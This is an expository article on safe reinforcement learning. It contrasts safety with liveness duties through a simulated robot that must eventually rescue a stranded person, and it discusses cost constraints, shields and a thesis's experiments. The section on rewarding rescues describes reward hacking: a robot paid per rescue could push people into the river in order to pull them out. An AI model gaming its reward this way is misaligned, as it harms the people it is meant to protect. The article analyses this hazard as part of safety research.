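# Duties Without a Deadline in Safe Reinforcement Learning: Eventual Rescue and Other Liveness Obligations

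## Safety, liveness and the duty to rescue eventually

Safe reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning that tries to prevent harm by agents that learn by trial and error. Most of its methods deal with prohibitions, such as those against hitting a pedestrian, overheating a motor or pushing someone into a river. Some duties instead require the agent to bring something about, but set no deadline. Computer scientists who prove programs correct have worked with both kinds of requirement since the 1970s. They call the prohibitions safety properties and the open-ended requirements liveness properties. Whether a given method can enforce a duty depends a good deal on which kind it is.

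A robot carrying a parcel over a bridge passes a person in the water below who cannot climb out alone but will not drown. There is no emergency, but the robot still has a duty to pull them out eventually. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) raises this case for a simulated bridge world. The robot has hardly failed when it first drives on, since it may mean to come back after the delivery. If it never turns round, it has certainly failed, but no particular step marks the failure, because however long the person has waited, the robot could still turn round at the next step and rescue them.

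### Agents, policies and traces

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. The usual model of its surroundings is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and the probability of each possible next state given the current state and action. In the bridge world, a state could record where the robot is and whether the person is in the water, and an action could be a move in one of four directions. A reward function assigns a number to each transition. In Dargasz's simplest version, the move that brings the parcel to its destination earns 1 and every other move earns 0.

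A policy is the rule by which the agent picks its actions. It may pick at random, and it may use the whole history as well as the current state. The best policy for a requirement about whole histories generally needs to use the history, as Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) point out in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*. Rewards that arrive later usually count for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, a number below 1, and the agent maximises the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 100 steps is worth about 0.37 at the start.

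If a policy runs for ever in an MDP, it produces a trace, an infinite sequence of states s₀ s₁ s₂ … Training mostly happens in episodes of finite length, but people often want a robot in service to carry on indefinitely, and infinite traces are the natural model for that. (The choice has consequences. If designers end every episode at step T and count an unfinished rescue as a failure, "eventually" has become "within T steps".)

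Because of chance, one policy can produce many different traces, so it makes sense to judge a policy by how probable the good ones are. For example, a robot might have a one-in-ten chance of pulling the person out at each step. The chance that the person is still in the water after 50 steps is 0.9⁵⁰, about half a percent, and the chance that they stay there forever is zero. This robot rescues the person almost surely, meaning with probability 1, but it isn't certain to meet any particular deadline.

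### A logic for traces

In *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, Pnueli (1977) divided most of the properties people want to prove about programs into invariance and eventuality. Invariance means that a condition holds throughout the run. Eventuality, which he thought even more important, means that whenever one situation arises, another eventually follows. His typical example was an operating system, which ideally never halts and must eventually grant every request, but he said the approach also applies to programs that drive robots.

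Linear temporal logic (LTL) grew out of this work. Its formulas consist of statements about single states, the ordinary connectives (¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or", → for "if … then") and a few operators for time:

- X p is true at a step if p is true at the next step.
- G p is true at a step if p is true then and at every later step ("always").
- F p is true at a step if p is true then or at some later step ("eventually").
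- p U q is true at a step if q is true then or later, and p is true at every step until that happens.

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at step 0. The operators can be nested, and their order matters. GF p means that at every step p is true then or at some later step, so p is true infinitely often. FG p means that p stays true from some step on. Yang and colleagues illustrate the operators with standard control exercises. Keeping a pole upright on a cart is G up, getting a car to the top of a hill is F goal, and swinging a pendulum up and then holding it there is FG up.

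### Two exact definitions

*Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) introduced the terms "safety" and "liveness" to describe properties of programs in which several processes run at once. Lamport later wrote that he "stole those terms from Petri nets", an older formalism in which they mean something slightly different. In the paper, safety means that "something will not happen", and liveness means that "something must happen". In its first example, one process puts messages into a buffer of limited size and another takes them out. The safety property is that the first process never writes to a full buffer and the second never reads from an empty one. The paper's example of liveness is that a program with correct input will terminate.

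Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made this precise. A property, for them, is simply a set of traces, namely those that have it. A property P is a safety property if every trace outside P has some finite beginning such that no continuation of that beginning lies in P. The bad thing happens at an identifiable step, and nothing afterwards can repair it. P is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states, whatever it contains, has at least one infinite continuation that lies in P. In symbols, with σᵢ for the first i states of σ:

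Safety: for every trace σ ∉ P there is an i such that, for every infinite β, σᵢβ ∉ P.

Liveness: for every finite α there is an infinite β such that αβ ∈ P.

There is no moment at which the robot fails, because its duty is a liveness property. A finite record α would prove that the robot had broken its duty only if every continuation of α also broke it, but by the definition of liveness, at least one continuation fulfils it. Alpern and Schneider considered it essential to a liveness property that "no partial execution is irremediable".

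Both definitions cover every sequence of states that one can write down, including sequences that the world does not permit. This matters a lot in practice, because a finite record combined with a model of the environment can establish a failure that the record alone cannot. Suppose the robot drives into a ditch it cannot get out of, and nobody else is around. "The person is eventually out" is still a liveness property, because one can write down a next state in which the person is on dry land. But anyone who knows about the ditch knows that the rescue will not happen. Similarly, someone who reads the robot's program and finds that it never turns back can conclude before step 1 that the policy will fail, which watching the robot could never establish.

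Safety properties are much easier to check than liveness properties, but a system can satisfy them by doing nothing. Manna and Pnueli (1990), in *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties*, describe a common mistake. Programmers specify that two processes must never be in their critical sections (the stretches of code that only one may execute at a time) at once, but forget to add that each process must get its turn. A program that never lets either process in meets that specification. Likewise, a robot that stands still on the bank forever obeys a rule against pushing people off the bridge, but it never rescues anyone.

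### Splitting a requirement in two

Many requirements combine safety and liveness. "Rescue the person, and push nobody off the bridge before you have done so" can be written as (¬push) U rescued. A push before the rescue violates this requirement permanently, so it is not a liveness property. Waiting forever also violates it, but at no identifiable moment, so it is not a safety property either. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so a trace satisfies it exactly when it satisfies both.

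Their proof uses topology, but Manna and Pnueli give a construction that does not. A finite beginning is hopeless if no continuation of it lies in P. The safety part consists of all traces without a hopeless beginning. The liveness part consists of P and all traces with a hopeless beginning. The safety part is a safety property because any trace outside it has a hopeless beginning, and so does every continuation of that beginning. The liveness part is a liveness property because every finite sequence of states has a continuation in it. If the sequence is not hopeless, it has a continuation in P, and if it is hopeless, all its continuations are in the liveness part by definition. A trace in both parts has no hopeless beginning, so it must be in P.

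In the example, the safety part is "no push before a rescue", which a robot can satisfy by waiting idly. The liveness part can be plain F rescued, which is simpler than the one the general construction produces and serves the same purpose. An engineer could therefore enforce the safety part perfectly and still get a robot that waits forever.

Two liveness properties can also be impossible to satisfy together. "End up parked on the north bank for good" and "end up parked on the south bank for good" are both liveness properties, because after any finite record the robot could still drive to either bank and stay there, but no trace satisfies both. Alpern and Schneider use a pair like this to show that, if there are at least two states, every property is the intersection of two liveness properties. An agent may therefore have two duties that it is unable from the outset to fulfil together, even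 though it can never be shown to have broken either one.

### Four formulas for the river

Let w stand for "someone is in the water", and assume for now that only one person can ever fall in. The table lists four requirements that sound similar.

| Requirement | Formula | Can success be certain after finitely many steps? | Can failure? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot never pushes the person in | G ¬push | no | yes | safety |
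| The person is out within k steps of falling in | G(w → F≤k ¬w) | no | yes | safety |
| The person, in the water from the start, comes out at some time | F rescued | yes | no | guarantee |
| After every fall the person comes out at some time | G(w → F ¬w) | no | no | recurrence |

If the robot breaks the ban on pushing, it does so at a definite step. No stretch of good behaviour proves that it will never push.

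In the deadline formula, F≤k ¬w means that w is false now or at one of the next k steps. A trace violates the formula exactly when w is true at k + 1 steps in a row. An observer can count those steps, so the formula is a safety property however large k is. *Sooner Is Safer Than Later* (Henzinger, 1992) discusses the same shift from liveness to safety in real-time systems, where a good thing that must happen within a fixed period behaves in many ways like a safety property, provided that time moves on. In an MDP, time always moves on because each step is a tick of the clock. The duty to rescue someone before they drown is also of this kind, since drowning sets the deadline.

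There are practical arguments for setting a deadline of k steps, but doing so changes the duty, because no choice of k, however large, gives a formula with the same meaning as "eventually". Suppose the person falls in repeatedly and spends one step in the water the first time, two the second, three the third, and so on. The robot gets them out every time, but for any fixed k, some rescues take longer than k steps.

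F rescued is the duty from the opening example. Once the person is on the bank, the duty is fulfilled, whatever the robot does next. Establishing failure requires inspecting the entire infinite trace in the worst case, as Yang and colleagues observe about F goal. The negation, G ¬rescued, is a safety property, which is why the answers for F rescued are those for the ban on pushing with "yes" and "no" exchanged.

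The standing duty, G(w → F ¬w), covers a person who may fall in more than once. It is equivalent to GF ¬w, "infinitely often the water is empty". If GF ¬w holds, then F ¬w is true at every step, including those at which someone is in the water, so G(w → F ¬w) holds. Conversely, if G(w → F ¬w) holds, then at any step either the water is empty, which makes F ¬w true immediately, or someone is in it, and the formula implies that they eventually come out. F ¬w is therefore true at every step, so GF ¬w holds.

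No finite record can show an observer that this duty has been fulfilled or broken, because the person might stay in the water for ever after it ends, which would break the duty, or stay dry, which would fulfil it. This is true even if the robot has already made a thousand prompt rescues. The formula also covers only whether someone is in the water, so a rescue by a passer-by satisfies it as well as one by the robot. A designer who cares about the difference would need another formula.

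### Where the formulas sit in the hierarchy

F rescued and GF ¬w are both liveness properties, but only the first can be fulfilled after finitely many steps. Manna and Pnueli's classification is finer than the division into safety and liveness. It defines four classes of properties using any chosen set of "good" finite prefixes. A trace satisfies a safety property if all its prefixes are good, a guarantee property if at least one is, a recurrence property if infinitely many are, and a persistence property if all are from some step on. Boolean combinations of safety and guarantee properties form the larger class "obligation", and those of recurrence and persistence properties form "reactivity", which covers everything that LTL can express.

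Manna and Pnueli named the "obligation" class for its typical member, a conditional promise that if p ever happens, then q must happen too. The name can mislead, because the class has nothing to do with moral duty. It includes the ban on pushing, along with every other safety property, but not the standing duty to get people out of the water. That duty has the form GF p, where p is a statement about single states. Manna and Pnueli show that such a formula is not equivalent to any finite combination of safety and guarantee formulas, so the duty sits strictly higher, among the recurrence properties.

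Their list of ways in which a system can respond to a stimulus shows how easily a designer could write down the wrong duty. Apply it to a river with many visitors, any of whom may fall in:

- An "obligation" formula could require that if anyone ever falls in, at least one rescue follows. A robot that makes one rescue and then never bothers again satisfies it.
- A recurrence formula requires that a rescue follows every fall.
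- A reactivity formula could require that if people fall in infinitely often, rescues happen infinitely often. If only finitely many people ever fall in, the robot may leave them all where they are.

Manna and Pnueli knew that this last formula is lax. They remark that any reasonable implementation would have to sincerely try to answer every request, and that the formula merely tolerates a finite number of failures. This standard is fair for requests to an operating system, but it seems clearly too weak for rescuing people from a river.

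The classes in this hierarchy do not line up with the older division between safety and liveness. The mixed requirement (¬push) U rescued is a guarantee property, because any run that satisfies it does so within a finite number of steps. It is not a liveness property, because a push before the rescue violates it permanently. Software can classify such requirements automatically. *Exploring the temporal hierarchy of Manna & Pnueli*, part of the documentation for the temporal logic library Spot, classifies 55 formula patterns that Dwyer and colleagues collected in 1998. Of these, 37 are safety properties, 12 are recurrence properties that belong to no lower class, and only one is purely a guarantee property. A pattern collection is weak evidence of how often engineers need each kind, but it suggests that GF requirements are not unusual.

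### More than one person

The letter w, "someone is in the water", causes trouble when there are several people. Suppose Anna falls into the river, and Ben falls in while the robot is pulling her out. While the robot is rescuing Ben, Anna falls in again, and this repeats forever. The robot rescues each of them every time, so each is on dry land infinitely often. But someone is always in the water, so w stays true and the trace violates GF ¬w.

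"Infinitely often nobody is in the water" is thus a stronger requirement than "each person is eventually out". It implies the weaker one because Anna and Ben are both out whenever the water is empty, but the overlapping falls show that the converse fails. A designer who wants the duty owed to each person needs a separate statement for each. If a means "Anna is in the water" and b means "Ben is in the water", the formula is GF ¬a ∧ GF ¬b. LTL cannot quantify over people, so the formula needs one term per person, and the designer must list everyone in advance.

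Manna and Pnueli show that a conjunction like this is still a recurrence property, and that it can be written as a single GF formula using operators that refer to earlier steps. For Anna and Ben, the recurring event is that Ben is out of the water for the first time since an earlier step at which Anna was out. This event happens infinitely often exactly when Anna and Ben are each out infinitely often. The current state is not enough to recognise the event, because when Ben is on the bank it also depends on what has happened since Anna was last there. A robot that is rewarded for each such event, or a program that checks for it, therefore needs to keep track of which of the two must be out next.

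## The bridge simulation: a stranded person who will not drown

The stranded person comes from Dargasz's master's thesis at Saarland University, which is mainly about how to build a learning agent that acts on moral reasons. In her simulation, a robot carries packages from the north bank of a river to the south bank while people walk around the area. If the robot bumps into someone on the bridge, it may push them into the river, and people can also fall in on their own at certain dangerous spots. Nobody gets out without the robot's help. In most versions, people in the water drown after a fixed number of steps, or with some probability at each step. One setting turns drowning off, so they stay in the water until the robot pulls them out.

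Dargasz models the version with drowning as a constrained Markov decision process, an MDP plus cost functions and a limit on how much of each cost may accumulate. One cost counts people the robot pushes into the river, another counts people who drown, and a designer can set both limits to zero. With drowning turned off, the drowning cost stays at zero whatever the robot does, so the robot can leave someone in the river forever without exceeding either limit.

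She concludes that this framework, at least in the version she introduced, cannot capture duties towards liveness properties. A few lines later she claims more broadly that such duties need methods that "go beyond the scope of Safe RL". Her argument supports the narrower claim better. She shows that safety constraints alone cannot enforce an eventual rescue, but "safe reinforcement learning" is a loose label, and she mentions that other researchers formulate constrained MDPs differently.

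### Three duties to rescue

"Rescue the person" could mean at least three things, which Dargasz separates near the end of the thesis:

- Pull them out as fast as possible. This is an optimisation problem, in which the robot has to find the best course of action and not merely an acceptable one.
- Pull them out before they drown. This amounts to the safety property "nobody ever drowns".
- Pull them out eventually. This is a liveness property.

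Dargasz argues that a robot that hurries also fulfills the other two duties. This is right for eventual rescue if the robot's moves have deterministic outcomes and some route leads to the person, because the fastest route then takes a finite number of steps. It is only roughly right for preventing drowning, because hurrying reduces the risk but the person may be too far away to reach in time.

When outcomes are uncertain, a robot told to rescue someone as fast as possible can also fail to guarantee eventual rescue, at least if "as fast as possible" means maximising a discounted reward, as it does in her experiments. Suppose a shortcut gets the robot to the person on its second move with probability 0.8, and otherwise wrecks the robot. The bridge is certain to work but takes ten moves. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a reward of 1 for the rescue, the expected discounted reward is 0.8 × 0.9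 = 0.72 for the shortcut and 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, for the bridge. The robot that maximises this reward takes the shortcut and leaves the person stranded for ever one time in five, although the bridge would have made rescue certain.

How the duty to rescue people before they drown relates to the duty to rescue them eventually depends on whether people left in the river drown. If they all eventually do, getting them out alive eventually is equivalent to getting them out before they drown. If nobody can drown, "nobody ever drowns" is true of every trace, including those in which the robot never stops for anyone.

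An agent that has learned only to rescue people before they drown will ignore the stranded person. In Dargasz's design, a duty takes effect when a certain fact holds, which for this duty is that someone is drowning. The stranded person isn't drowning, so the agent has no reason to interrupt its delivery.

### How the agent gets its duties

Dargasz builds on *Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024), which used the same bridge and proposed an agent that learns moral reasons from feedback. The agent represents these reasons as default rules, which the philosopher John Horty uses to formalise reasoning with conflicting reasons. A default rule links a fact to a duty. For example, "someone is in the water" supports the duty to rescue them, and "someone is on the bridge" supports the duty not to push them off. A stronger rule can override a weaker one.

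At each step, a reasoning unit finds the rules whose conditions currently hold and checks whether the resulting duties conflict. Two duties conflict if no available action complies with both. In that case, the agent follows the higher-ranked rule. If it hasn't learned a ranking yet, it chooses at random to avoid getting stuck.

The agent starts without any rules and learns them from a "moral judge". In Dargasz's experiments the judge was a hand-written program, but she eventually wants people to fill the role. If the agent does something wrong, the judge returns the duty it should have followed and the fact that supports this duty. Together these form a rule, which the agent adds if it is new and ranks above all the rules it has just acted on. Suppose someone is in the water, someone else is blocking the bridge, and the agent happens to choose the duty not to push. A judge that ranks rescue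 higher will return "someone is in the water, so rescue them". From then on, the agent puts rescue first whenever these two duties conflict.

Once the agent knows its duties, it needs ways of turning them into moves. Dargasz sorts duties into prohibitions and goals. For the prohibition on pushing, she trained a network to estimate how likely each move is to push someone off the bridge, and a filter blocks moves with an estimate above 0.8. For the goal of rescue, she trained a separate network with deep Q-learning, in which the network estimates how much discounted reward each action will lead to. While a rescue duty is in force, this network has complete control of the robot and the delivery has to wait. A third network handles deliveries. Dargasz sees the ability to pursue moral goals as an advantage over the norm-based agents that Emery Neufeld and colleagues developed in Vienna, which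 in her view only enforce prohibitions.

### What the agents did

The main experiment used a 7 × 7 grid with a single bridge. One person crosses the bridge, and another walks along the south bank until they reach a dangerous spot and fall in. If the robot collides with someone on the bridge, that person always falls into the water. People drown after 15 steps, but the robot can't observe how long they have left. Dargasz trained the rescue and delivery networks for 3,000 episodes each and the pushing network on 30,000 random situations. The robot then received feedback for 100 episodes from a judge that ranked rescuing people above not pushing them.

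In 1,000 test episodes, the robot delivered every package. Somebody ended up in the water in 631 episodes, and the robot earned the rescue reward 631 times. It pushed people off the bridge 44 times, the same number of times it detected a conflict between its duties. This is good evidence that the robot learned the ranking the judge taught it, but it doesn't show that the ranking is right.

For comparison, Dargasz trained an agent using Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' method, which combines the rewards for delivering, rescuing and not pushing into a single number. The method calculates how heavily to weight the moral rewards so that the policy with the highest combined reward also earns the most moral reward. For this map, the weight was about 3.5. After 30,000 training episodes, the agent delivered every package, earned the rescue reward in all 874 episodes with someone in the water, and pushed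 nobody.

The table gives these results and those of some harder tests. Each row covers 1,000 episodes, and the robot delivered its package in every episode.

| Test | Agent | Episodes with someone in the water | Rescue rewards | Pushes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main map | reason-based | 631 | 631 | 44 |
| Main map | multi-objective | 874 | 874 | 0 |
| Always starts in a conflict, 10% chance of drowning per step | reason-based | 1,000 | 761 | 456 |
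| Always starts in a conflict, 30% chance of drowning per step | reason-based | 1,000 | 413 | 450 |
| Dangerous spot moved after training | reason-based | 396 | 99 | 0 |
| Dangerous spot moved after training | multi-objective | 791 | 61 | 7 |
| 9 × 9 grid with three bridges | reason-based | 577 | 568 | 40 |

On the main map, both agents rescued someone whenever there was someone to rescue, so the multi-objective agent's 874 rescues don't mean that it was more reliable. It had learned where the person on the south bank would fall in and waited there, while the reason-based agent often finished its delivery before the fall. The agents differed in pushes because the multi-objective agent had in effect learned that 15 steps leave enough time to let the person on the bridge move on first, while the reason-based agent rushed across because its ranking required it.

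Dargasz regards both habits of the multi-objective agent as overfitting. A real robot wouldn't know where people will fall in or exactly how long they can stay afloat. This seems right, but it is a weak argument against reward-based agents in general. As she points out, training on maps with different drowning times might solve the problem, though the method she compared against can't handle random environments. Her own agent's navigation also overfits. When she moved the dangerous spot from the bank to a bridge, the rescue network kept steering towards the old place, and the agent earned only 99 rescue rewards in the 396 episodes with someone in the water. Her design made this easier to fix, because she could retrain the rescue network alone, whereas the multi-objective agent needed a new weight and complete retraining. On the larger grid, calculating the weight didn't finish within two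 hours.

The two tests with random drowning show a drawback of a strict ranking. With a 30% chance of drowning per step, the robot pushed someone in more often than it received a rescue reward. Dargasz defends the ranking on the grounds that the judge has no access to these probabilities, and considers it a strength that small changes in them don't suddenly change the agent's priorities. But she also says that an agent should in principle be able to take likely consequences into account, which this agent can't do.

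In one experiment, Dargasz turned drowning off. The robot could take the shortest route to a person in the water or a slightly longer one that passed the delivery point. Both the reason-based and the multi-objective agent took the shortest route. The reason-based agent was following the duty to rescue as fast as possible, and the multi-objective agent's rewards favored the same route. Dargasz analyzes the eventual duty but never taught it to an agent or tested it, and she leaves agents with liveness duties to future work.

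The experiment still shows what is lost by replacing "eventually" with "as fast as possible". When someone is stuck but in no danger, Dargasz thinks the robot should presumably deliver the package on the way, since people built it to make deliveries. The robot may do this if its duty is to rescue the person eventually, but not if it must hurry.

Testing the duty to rescue the person eventually would also have required a different set-up. The episodes stopped after 100 steps, so a robot that would have turned back at step 101 looks the same as one that never would have.

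### Rewarding rescues without rewarding pushes

The agent learns from the judge that it must rescue people, but not how. How it rescues them depends on the reward that Dargasz chose for the rescue network, which the agent receives only when the water goes from having someone in it to having nobody in it. She warns that rewarding each rescue would probably teach the agent to push people in so that it could rescue them. This would be reward hacking, which means exploiting a reward in a way that its designer did not intend.

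Here is an example with her discount factor of 0.9. Someone is in the water, four moves away from the robot, and a second person is standing next to the robot on the bridge. If the robot gets a reward of 1 for each rescue, going straight to the first person yields 0.9³, or about 0.73. The robot could instead push the second person in on its first move, pull them out on its second, and reach the first person on its fifth. This yields 0.9 + 0.9⁴, or about 1.56, more than double the reward for going straight to the first person. If the robot is rewarded only when the water is empty, the push delays the reward by one move and reduces it from 0.73 to 0.66.

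The safer reward doesn't remove the incentive entirely. A robot that collected it indefinitely could wait until the water was empty, push someone in, pull them out and earn the reward again. Two other parts of the set-up guard against this. Training episodes for the rescue network end as soon as everyone is out, and the trained agent hands control to this network only if someone is already in the water. An engineer who reused the reward without these features could run into the original problem.

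Rewarding the robot only when the water is empty also fits some versions of the duty better than others. If Anna and Ben keep falling in so that at least one of them is always in the water, the robot never receives a reward, however often it rescues them. The simulation removes people who drown from the map, so Dargasz's printed reward formula would also give a reward when the last person in the water drowns. Her code evidently handles this differently, because the agent received only 761 rewards in the 1,000 episodes with a 10% chance of drowning.

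Dargasz considers two alternatives to designing the reward by hand. The agent could learn it from human feedback, in which case the same people would shape both its duties and its idea of how to fulfil them. Or a designer could write the duty in linear temporal logic and derive the reward from the formula. This might lead the agent to better strategies than people would think of, but also to ones they find harder to accept.

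### Causing harm and allowing it

In the experiments, the judge taught the robot to push one person into the river if that was necessary to save another. Many people would object that it is worse to harm someone than to fail to help them. Philosophers call this the doctrine of doing and allowing harm.

Dargasz connects the doctrine to a technical difference between two safety properties. The first, "The robot never pushes anyone off the bridge", would hold automatically if the robot weren't there. The robot only has to avoid certain moves, which a filter can enforce. The second, "Nobody ever drowns", may fail because the robot does nothing. To uphold it, the robot has to abandon its delivery and reach the person in the water, and few courses of action will succeed. Violating the first property means causing harm, while violating the second by letting someone drown means allowing it.

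Philosophers disagree about whether this difference matters morally. Philippa Foot, who defended the doctrine, imagined rescuers driving to save five people from drowning. She thought they may drive past one other person who needs help but may not run over someone stuck on the road ahead. James Rachels argued against the doctrine with the case of two men who each stand to gain from the death of a young cousin. One drowns the boy in the bath. The other arrives with the same plan, sees the boy slip and hit his head, and watches him drown. Rachels thought the second man was no better than the first. Defenders can reply that both men are so malicious that any difference between their acts is hard to see, and that one such pair doesn't show that the difference never matters.

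Foot's case of the blocked road is close to the robot's dilemma. The doctrine counts against the judge's ranking, though less strongly than in her example, because someone who falls off the bridge doesn't necessarily die. The robot can pull them out, and in Dargasz's tests it did so before going on to the other person. If drowning is turned off in the simulation, the argument for waiting seems stronger because the person already in the water loses only time, though leaving them there forever would still be allowing harm.

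### Ranking the duties

Dargasz proposes a ranking that deals with most of these cases. Rescuing people before they drown comes first, not pushing anyone off the bridge comes next, and rescuing people as fast as possible comes last. Suppose someone is blocking the bridge:

- If the person in the water will drown unless the robot crosses immediately, it crosses, even at the risk of pushing someone in.
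- If there is time to wait, waiting complies with both of the higher duties. Only the duty to hurry speaks against it, and that has the lowest rank, so the robot waits.
- If the person can't drown, the robot also waits for the bridge to clear. Then it goes to rescue them as fast as it can.

The ranking thus gives the stranded person a claim to be rescued, without letting the robot push anyone else into the water for their sake. To apply it, the robot needs some idea of how much time is left, which the experiments hid from it. The ranking also doesn't guarantee an eventual rescue. If there is only one bridge and someone always stands on it, the ban on pushing takes priority at every step, and the stranded person is never rescued. That may be the right outcome, but the judge should choose it deliberately, and the ranking contains no rule about eventual rescue for the judge to rank.

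Adding a duty to rescue the person eventually would have no effect in this architecture. Dargasz defines an action as complying with a duty if at least one course of action beginning with it fulfils the duty. Waiting nearly always complies with the eventual duty, because the robot could wait now and rescue the person later. The same is true at every later step, so the duty would never conflict with a reason to wait, and a robot could comply with it at every step without ever fulfilling it. The duty to rescue as fast as possible avoids this problem because it leaves the robot only one permissible action in each situation.

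Another idea in the thesis runs into the same difficulty. To make the agent less rigid, Dargasz suggests that an action could count as fulfilling a duty if its expected reward is above some threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 and the robot is five moves away from the stranded person, waiting one step and then going has an expected reward of 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, so waiting counts as fulfilling the duty. If the person could drown, the falling chance of a rescue would eventually push the expected reward below the threshold. But if the person can't drown, the expected reward is the same after each wait, so waiting always counts as fulfilling the duty.

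*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, a later paper by Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), generalises the design to other kinds of AI agents, including chatbots. One module derives which types of action are morally permissible, the original agent proposes a concrete action, and a guard checks whether the proposal fits one of the permissible types. Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues want to describe these types in a temporal logic, and they mention the separation of liveness from safety as one benefit of expressing duties in symbols. They leave both the temporal logic and the automatic construction of the guard to future work. Their worked example is a therapy chatbot that must decide whether to report a risk of self-harm. A guard for the duty to rescue the person eventually would need to do more than check whether the next action is compatible with a later rescue, because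 waiting would always pass that test.

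## Why cost limits and action filters cannot force an eventual rescue

Dargasz's cost for drowning never applies to the stranded person, so a designer could instead assign a cost to every step that someone spends in the water. This helps, but at least when costs are discounted, any limit on the total cost is either stricter than the duty to rescue the person eventually or too weak to ensure a rescue.

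### A price on every step in the water

The standard definition of a constrained MDP goes back to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman, and *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses it. Each step has a cost c as well as a reward. The agent looks for the policy π with the highest expected discounted reward among those that satisfy

J_c(π) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d,

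where d is a limit that the designer chooses.

Let the cost be 1 for each step the person spends in the water, and let γ be 0.99. If the robot gets them out after n steps, the total is 1 + 0.99 + … + 0.99ⁿ⁻¹ = 100(1 − 0.99ⁿ). If it never does, the total is 100.

Suppose first that every move is deterministic. A cost limit of 50 then sets a deadline of 68 steps, because the robot may wait n steps only if 0.99ⁿ is at least 0.5. Limits of 90, 99 and 99.9 set deadlines of 229, 458 and 687 steps. Every limit below 100 sets some deadline, because a long enough finite wait will exceed it. A limit of 100 removes the deadline, but it also removes the duty to rescue, because the robot may then leave the person there forever.

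If outcomes are certain, requiring a cost strictly below 100 correctly separates policies that eventually perform a rescue from those that never do. But if a rescue takes time away from deliveries, the robot has no best policy, because postponing the rescue further always increases its discounted reward slightly. When outcomes depend on chance, the requirement is also very weak, because any policy with even a tiny probability of a rescue satisfies it.

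A more serious problem is that the limit applies only to the expected cost. Suppose the robot is right next to the person and can pull them out before the first charge. It tosses a fair coin to decide whether to do so or leave them there forever. Its expected cost is ½ × 0 + ½ × 100 = 50, so a limit of 50 allows this policy.

The coin toss can even be optimal. Suppose a rescue makes the robot miss deliveries worth 1 at the time of the rescue. A robot that always waits 68 steps loses 0.99⁶⁸, or about 0.505, in discounted reward. The robot that tosses a coin loses 0.5, which is slightly better. In this example, both the lost reward and the cost depend only on the expected value of 0.99ᴺ, where N is the number of steps before the rescue (infinite if there is none). Delaying every rescue moderately therefore counts the same as rescuing half of the people promptly and abandoning the rest.

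*Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) describes the guarantee as only statistical, since it doesn't prohibit individual violations. To address this, *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a run-time check that allows an action only if its own cost is below a threshold that depends on the remaining budget. This check makes sense for pushing, but not for the stranded person. While they are in the water, every action has a cost of 1, whichever way the robot drives, so the check would block either all actions or none.

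A low cost limit makes abandonment unlikely. Leaving the person forever with probability q adds at least 100q to the expected cost, so a limit of 5 keeps q at or below 5%. But when outcomes are certain, the same limit is also a deadline of 5 steps. *SB-TRPO* (2025) recommends a limit of zero for hard safety requirements. Because costs are never negative, an expected cost of zero means that the robot almost surely incurs no cost. If the cost is time in the water, however, no policy can meet this limit when someone has already fallen in. Dargasz similarly warns that zero limits on both of her costs, pushing and drowning, might rule out every action in a dilemma. She also doubts that rescuing people belongs among the constraints, and finds it more natural to say that the robot has to switch tasks.

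Dropping the discount factor changes the result. If the robot runs forever and every step in the water counts fully, never rescuing the person has an infinite cost, so any finite limit forces a rescue almost surely. But a limit of 500 also requires the average wait to be at most 500 steps, which the duty does not. (Costs averaged over the whole infinite run are an exception, because any finite wait averages out to zero.)

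Even a well-chosen limit constrains only the policy that training is supposed to reach. Learning algorithms typically maximise the reward minus λ times the excess cost, and adjust the penalty weight λ depending on whether the agent is over the limit. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that such methods are often effective but can't provably guarantee safety at any time. Shields are meant to provide this guarantee, including during training.

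### How a safety shield works

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, adapted shields to reinforcement learning. One of their examples is a hot water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the inflow valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. They construct the shield as follows:

1. The designer writes the requirement as a safety formula. A program translates it into an automaton, a small machine that follows the run and enters an error state if the run violates the formula.
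2. The designer supplies a coarse model of the environment, which must allow everything that the real environment can do. For the tank, it is enough to know that between 0 and 1 litres flow out per second, and between 1 and 2 flow in if the valve is open.
3. A program combines the automaton and the model into a game. At each turn, the environment chooses what happens and the system chooses an action. The system wins if it never reaches an error state. The game for the tank has 602 states.
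4. The program computes the winning region. It deletes the states from which the environment can force an error at the next turn, then those from which it can force the game into a deleted state, and so on until nothing changes.
5. At run time, the shield allows an action only if it is certain to lead to a state in the winning region.

The tank's shield stops the agent from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add six litres. The shield therefore intervenes before anything has gone wrong. An engineer can place a shield in front of the agent, so that the agent chooses from a list of safe actions, or behind it, so that the shield replaces unsafe choices.

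Alshiekh and colleagues prove that these shields enforce the formula and block an action only when doing so is necessary under the model. The guarantee no longer holds if the real environment does something that the model excludes.

Checking one move at a time is enough in safety games in particular, because the system wins just by staying in the winning region. A run that never leaves that region never reaches an error state.

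Alshiekh and colleagues compute the shield only from the safety part of a specification. If the specification is "push nobody, and rescue the person eventually", the safety part is the ban on pushing, so the shield leaves out the rescue from the start. A designer who has a model of the environment could try to improve on this with a shield that keeps the robot in states from which it can still reach the person.

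### Delivering parcels forever

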